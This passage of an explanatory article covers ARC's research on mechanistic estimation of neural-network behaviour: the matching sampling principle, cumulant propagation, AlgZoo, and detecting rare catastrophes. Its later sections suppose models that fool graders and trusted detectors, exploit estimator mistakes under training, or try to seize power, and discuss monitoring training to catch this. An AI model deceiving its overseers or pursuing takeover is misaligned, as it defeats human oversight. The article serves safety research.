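ARC expects the explanation for a neural network to be written in a formal language and read by another algorithm. The explanation would be as incomprehensible to people as the list of weights, and perhaps as long.

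### The matching sampling principle

ARC has a conjecture about how good such estimates can be, called the matching sampling principle. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that picks out a particular question about the network. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and that every choice of weights has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that G has three properties for any tolerance ε:

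1. It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is at most what a sampler would expect from 1/ε² runs:

 E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator gets roughly as much time as 10,000 runs take and has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples. Without the contexts, the explanation could simply contain the answer. With them, it would need the answers to every possible question, and it is too short to hold them all.

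The third property has no formal definition, so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical claim. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, offers the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule covers every part of the model as well as the whole. An estimator may still choose at random which inputs to examine.

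To see why the principle might be true, suppose that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a rough calculation predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that such a large gap over so many inputs must have a cause. Some of the circuit's parts may be correlated because they share inputs, and the explanation can then describe that correlation. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to list the ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination.

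If the estimator had time to check only half of those combinations, it would do only slightly better than a sampler. This is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling in every case will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method so far summarises the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method works forward through the network:

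1. Start with the inputs. If they are independent draws from a standard bell curve, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. Multiply by the weights, which changes the cumulants by exact formulas. For example, the variance of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is w₁²Var(x₁) + w₂²Var(x₂) + 2w₁w₂Cov(x₁, x₂).
3. Apply the neurons' activation function. The method approximates this function by a series of polynomials, uses them to calculate the new cumulants, and drops all those above some order K.
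4. Repeat for each layer and report the mean of the output.

If the inputs to the earlier two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, we can calculate its mean output exactly without running it. The difference x₁ − x₂ has variance 2, so each neuron has a mean of 1/√π, about 0.564, and the mean of y is 2/√π, about 1.128.

Rare events are harder to estimate. The variance of y is about 0.727, and a normally distributed variable with the same mean and variance would exceed 4 about 0.04% of the time. In fact, y does so 0.47% of the time, about 12 times as often. Tracking higher-order statistics helps correct such errors.

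In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested the method on networks with random weights and n neurons in each layer. For a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and they proved that their best version of the method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε, and its guarantee holds on average over random networks.

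Dropping the higher orders works because different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated. But each neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so Wu, Lecomte and colleagues had to separately calculate the terms in which a neuron appears more than once. When they left out this correction and a smaller one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compared error with the number of arithmetic operations in experiments on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. The method was about 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better for those with four. With eight, it became worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It often took longer to run than sampling even where it used fewer operations, which the paper attributes to unoptimised code.

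The method did especially well on rare events. With the same number of operations, a sampler could run the network 5,695 times, which is too few to estimate probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it still beat the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly 10,000 times lower.

ARC also wants to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training may never sample a rare disaster and so do nothing to prevent it. With an estimate of the disaster's probability, a developer could train the network to lower that estimate. In a first test, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

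### Trained networks

A network with random weights has no learned goal or planted backdoor to find. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with training as the much harder inductive step.

Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the method drops them. For example, a password check depends on all the letters together and may be barely detectable from the letters taken two or three at a time. ARC proposes giving the estimator advice about which high-order terms to track, and updating that advice at each step of training. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained.

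ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, shows how hard even tiny trained networks are to understand. Some of the models find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully understands one of these, which has ten parameters and handles lists of two. When the two numbers are nearly equal, this model in effect compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore errs in only about 1 in 2π × 2,048 cases, or 1 in 13,000. Estimating this rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

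ARC more or less understands a model with 32 parameters and can estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. The next model it studied closely has 432 parameters, takes lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one item left out, which is the second-largest number if the item left out is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a better model by hand, but 11 of the original's 16 neurons remained mostly unexplained, and ARC could not produce a competitive estimate. It has set this as an open challenge.

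In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano announced his return as executive director. He wrote in the comments that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter there claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code was private. The calculated accuracy also matched an estimate from sampling to six decimal places, which is hard to explain unless both used the same inputs or the sample was very large.

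### Real inputs and a definition of catastrophe

The random-network result also relies on inputs that follow a simple formula. No formula describes what people will type into a chatbot, and nobody can deduce from a model's weights how many users want help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples. Its reason is that training has optimised the model, but not the world, to look good to people and perhaps to fool them. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, samples can supply the mean and a mechanistic method can complete the estimate. This reasoning is weaker when the inputs come from attackers, who optimise their prompts to cause failures.

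The estimator also needs a precise definition of the failure. ARC suggests a detector made of several trusted models that investigate each output at length. A cleverer model might fool them, as it might fool any grader.

Christiano does not expect an estimator to ever report that a model is trying to seize power. Developers could instead use it to estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and he expects that estimate to jump when the model starts trying to seize power. He concedes that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

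If developers train the model to lower the estimate, the training will tend to exploit the estimator's mistakes. The estimator therefore has to stay accurate on networks optimised against it, which is much harder than being accurate on average over random networks.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

Finding the explanation may be harder still. Programs can be obfuscated, so the structure in the finished weights might be impossible to find in a reasonable time. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording each new piece of structure as training adds it. In the version of the principle that it calls "train and explain", a second algorithm monitors training and builds the explanation alongside it, in a similar amount of time. This might double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

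Watching how a model is produced can also reveal facts that are very hard to recover afterwards. Suppose a developer generates many random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. The weights of that network contain no short explanation for its strange average, but someone who saw the selection would expect it.

This plan would not help an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights. The developer would have to build the explanation during training, and the auditor would have to trust it or have some way to check it.

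### Objections and forecasts

A former ARC researcher, who left in January 2025, has published detailed doubts about the programme. One is that some facts about a network have no explanation inside it. For example, a model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, so the estimator has to accept this as given. But if the estimator can also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as given, it will miss deception entirely. The researcher did not see how to allow the first assumption while ruling out the second.

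The search for explanations could also use its limited compute on the wrong things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might work out the theory of gravity before it found anything relevant to deception.

ARC's answers became more definite in 2026. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting, such as a game of chess between two programs, and to take only facts about outside data as given. It also prefers simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", to ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. As for the search budget, the explanation is supposed to capture all the structure the model has learned, and the estimator deals with unstructured detail by computing for longer. These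 answers are easier to test than the earlier ones, but Christiano wrote in August that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

He describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, and he puts the chance of this at less than even.

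Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. The former researcher thought ARC's chances were much lower than ARC did. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the programme is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months of his post, which means by August 2027.
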